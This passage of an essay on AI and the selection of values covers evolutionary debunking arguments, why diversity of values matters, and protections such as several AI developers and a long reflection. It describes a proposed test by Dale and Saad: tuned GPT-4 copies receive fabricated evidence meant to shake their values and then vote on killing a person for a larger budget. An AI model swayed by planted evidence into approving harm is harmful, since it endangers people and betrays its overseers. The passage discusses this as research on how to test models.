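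Nearly anyone is glad of the process that produced their values, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in an essay on Hanson's views about AI. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be. Most of us are glad that history gave us our own values and not those of the ancient Greeks, but that doesn't count in favour of the process that did it. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve of the change after full reflection. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then by his own standards he would have been mistaken to prevent its abolition. Hanson can't easily appeal to this test, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. And if the Greeks would still be horrified after reflection, their example gives us little reason to let competition reshape our own values.

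### If selection is blind to moral truth

Evolutionary debunking arguments use the origins of our values to challenge our reasons for holding them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of a man who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that he once took a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief could still be true, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it.

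Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Natural selection gave our ancestors basic tendencies, such as caring for their children and returning favours, and these strongly influenced the values people hold today. If selection had nothing to do with the independent truths, our values would match them only by extraordinary luck. A realist can answer that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise these truths. Street treats that answer as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one explains more. People who felt they had a reason to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not there really was such a reason.

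Street's main argument concerns natural selection, but she notes that a similar dilemma arises for any cause that has a large enough influence on our values and can be explained without mentioning moral truth. Such causes could include competition between cultures, drift and the training of AI models. A realist who accepts this has little moral reason to prefer selected values. If only one of a hundred rival values is correct, and correctness has no bearing on which value wins, the correct one has a 1 per cent chance whether the winner is drawn at random or selected by competition. Chance may even give better odds if it acts separately in many places. If ten isolated worlds each draw a value at random, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them is right. Ten worlds under the same strong selection will probably all end up with the same value, so the chance that any of them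 is right stays close to 1 per cent.

Some realists defend the link between selection and truth. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that evolution may have selected humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it selected cheetahs for speed. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to such a link are flawed.

Realists have a stronger case with culture than with genes, because people can adopt a norm after hearing an argument for it. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, describes how early humans could have discovered moral truths by reasoning and punished anyone who broke the resulting rules, which would have favoured people with a sense of those truths. He thinks this probably didn't happen. He also rejects Michael Huemer's argument that societies are converging on liberalism because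 people have recognised that it is correct. In Cofnas's account, many people support liberal values out of self-interest, and prosperous, peaceful societies make empathy easier. The moral trends that Strimling and colleagues found fit either view, since an argument from fairness could persuade people because it is sound or because they evolved to care about fairness.

Even for a moral realist, the merits of selection depend on how values spread. Persuasion might have some connection with moral truth, but it is hard to see how conquest could, so Premise 5 is more plausible for values that spread by persuasion.

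Street's argument also casts doubt on reflection, the filter MacAskill prefers, as a way to correct for evolution's influence on our values. She argues that people can only assess some of their values in the light of others, which have the same origins, and compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to exempt one principle, that we have reason to promote the good of all sentient beings impartially, because they see no evolutionary explanation for it. Cofnas offers one. He admits that it is speculative, but says the same of every evolutionary explanation of a moral belief.

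Street's solution is to give up realism. One alternative is constructivism, on which a person's true values are those that would survive scrutiny in light of their other values. On this view, it doesn't matter that natural selection didn't track independent moral truths, because there are none. Selected and chance values start with the same standing, and the test is whether their holders would keep them after thinking them through. This doesn't support premise 5 either, but it does restore a role for reflection. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) similarly has antirealists replace "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after an ideal process of reflection.

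But constructivists can't ignore where values come from. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if fully informed about its evolutionary history. By constructivist standards, the belief is mistaken. Similarly, a council might drop its harsh treatment of thieves if it learned that the policy came from whichever developer had the most chips, or it might find its own reasons to keep the policy.

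Premise 5 therefore holds in a limited form. Unlike chance, selection removes values that quickly ruin their holders. But among values people could live with, selection gives us little reason to prefer the winner unless it won by persuasion.

### How selection reduces diversity

Loss of diversity is a separate objection to concentrated AI, and selection wouldn't fix it. Suppose half the towns jail first-time thieves and half forgive them, and each round jailing is 5 per cent more likely to be copied than forgiving. If the population is large enough for chance not to matter, fewer than 1 per cent of towns still forgive after a hundred rounds, and the chance that two random towns disagree falls from 50 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Under drift alone, among a thousand equally influential towns, that chance would have fallen only to about 45 per cent on average.

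Forgiveness can survive despite its disadvantage if the regions are separate and favour different policies, if rare policies are more attractive, if towns keep reintroducing it, or if somebody protects it. The table gives an example of each, again ignoring chance.

| What sustains forgiveness | Long-run share of towns that forgive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Two equal regions favour opposite policies by 5 per cent, and one town in a hundred copies across the border | 84% in one region, 16% in the other |
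| Jail's advantage falls by 2 points for every 10 points it gains above half | 25% |
| One in a hundred towns that copy jail tries forgiveness instead | 21% |
| Twenty of the thousand towns always forgive | 42% |

In this example, separation works only because the regions favour different policies. If jail had the advantage in each, both regions would end up with it.

Protection has such a large effect because the twenty protected towns never convert, while other towns keep copying them. With 48 protected towns, jail would eventually disappear everywhere else, even though it is the more attractive policy. If nobody copied the protected towns, forgiveness would stay at 2 per cent. So protecting a value can mean deciding which value prevails, and whoever chooses what to protect has a great deal of power.

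### Reasons to want diversity

One reason to keep rival values is that people will have alternatives if the dominant values turn out to be wrong. Like insurance, keeping them is sensible while nobody knows whether the dominant values are right, even if the alternatives are never needed. It would be pointless only if people could be sure that their values were right, and debunking arguments make that certainty hard to justify.

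In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill describes a case in which dividing up decisions makes things worse. Suppose a good future requires the right answer to five questions, such as what rights digital minds should have and who may own other star systems, and that one wrong answer ruins everything. If five people each decide one question and are each right 80 per cent of the time, all five are right only 33 per cent of the time. A single ruler who gets everything right 40 per cent of the time, and everything wrong otherwise, does better. This counts against splitting the questions between decision-makers, but not against having several societies that each answer all five. MacAskill adds that people should be sceptical of their ability to identify responsible rulers, especially if they pick themselves.

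Another reason is that people with different values can argue and trade with each other. This would matter much less if everyone would converge on the right view anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts thought that in good conditions even a global dictator would work out what is best and do it.

They doubt this. People agree today that health and wealth matter partly because both help with almost any goal, and the agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. In the same way, two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement also comes from pressure. For example, the Mormon Church prohibited polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

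The paper's main argument against convergence applies under both moral realism and antirealism. If realism is true, the correct moral view may be so strange that people who learn it won't want to act on it. Under antirealism, people who start with different values need not end up with the same ones. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest total of happiness over suffering, could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind could have them.

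Such disagreements matter more if another of their claims is true, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. If many different futures would be nearly as good as the best, people could disagree about the details without losing much value.

If the dominant values are good in outline but wrong in some details, people with rival values can help find the mistakes. An archive of old arguments could partly replace these people as critics, but not as trading partners. In an example from Forethought, most people want a familiar sort of utopia, while a minority wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other reachable galaxy, each would get nearly everything it wanted. This works only if the minority still exists and has something to bargain with. But if the majority's values were exactly right, the bargain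 would give most of the universe to people who would use it less well.

Fairness is a reason for diversity even then. If a majority forces a forgiving town to jail its thieves, the town has a complaint whether or not jail is the better policy. But fairness protects values only indirectly, by protecting the people who hold them. If every forgiving town changed its mind after a free and open debate, forgiveness would disappear without anyone being wronged. Fairness also doesn't protect a norm such as slavery, which denies other people the same freedom.

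### Protections and their costs

Having several independent AI developers is probably the least drastic protection. Forethought recommends that military AI come from more than one provider, to make it harder for a small group to seize power. But rivals may race each other and neglect safety. Models from different companies also give similar answers, so adding companies won't necessarily widen the range of values.

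Dale and Saad propose deliberately building in the differences. In their scheme, a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks can act only when most or all of its members agree. As a test, they suggest tuning three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes in duties that don't depend on consequences) and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show the three models fabricated evidence that evolution produced the belief that early death is bad for reasons unconnected with moral truth. The models would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical, and a single vote against would prevent the killing.

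The scheme assumes that inaction is safe, which Dale and Saad acknowledge is false in combat or on a motorway. Its members might also make the same mistakes. Two models that are each wrong one time in ten would both be wrong in 1 per cent of cases if their errors were independent, but in about 4.5 per cent with the average error correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured.

Temporary commitments limit how long a mistake can last. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later and took four years. But good rules expire too.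 If a law protecting minorities has a 95 per cent chance of renewal every 19 years, its chance of surviving ten renewals is only 60 per cent. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to questions that people don't yet understand, such as the rights of digital minds, than to basic protections for people.

Strong boundaries between groups would do more for diversity, but with much greater drawbacks. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson says that dividing the world into many small, insular cultures would help to restore selection, but would be hard to enforce and would greatly slow innovation. He says more poverty, war and disease might also help, but with "obviously severe costs". Selection between groups requires some groups to fail, and the people in them would suffer.

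Boundaries also protect harmful norms. If a strict sect keeps out foreign ideas, a girl who grows up in it may never learn that girls elsewhere go to school. A right to leave would help her, but anyone who wants both strong boundaries and free exit has to accept that some groups will lose too many of their children to survive.

Slowing AI development would give people more time to decide which of these measures they want. MacAskill thinks a country or coalition with a large lead could slow down at the crucial moment without being overtaken. He admits that having one dominant country or coalition would increase the risk of autocracy, so he prefers plans that divide power within the leading country or among several democracies.

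The most ambitious proposal is the long reflection that MacAskill recommends, which would come before irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes estimates that it should take anywhere from centuries to millions of years.

Hanson's worry about a central power becomes much more serious over such long periods. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that somebody takes over the institutions enforcing the pause and uses them to impose their own values. The chance of avoiding this is 90 per cent over a century, 37 per cent over a thousand years, and about one in 22,000 over ten thousand years.

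If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right about convergence, more reflection may also leave people disagreeing more. Some people wouldn't act on their conclusions anyway. Billionaires could afford to act on almost any moral conclusion, yet by Moorhouse and MacAskill's estimate they give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn. A long reflection could still succeed without consensus if it ended in trade, but people with different values would have to keep enough power throughout to bargain at the end.

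MacAskill's broader goal is "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can steer towards a very good future without having chosen one in advance. The risk of catastrophe would be low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. A long reflection is one version, but smaller steps could also help. For example, governments could agree to ban claims on other star systems for twenty years, then decide whether to renew the ban. This wouldn't require a world government or agreement about values, but a country that broke the ban could gain an enormous advantage over those that kept it.
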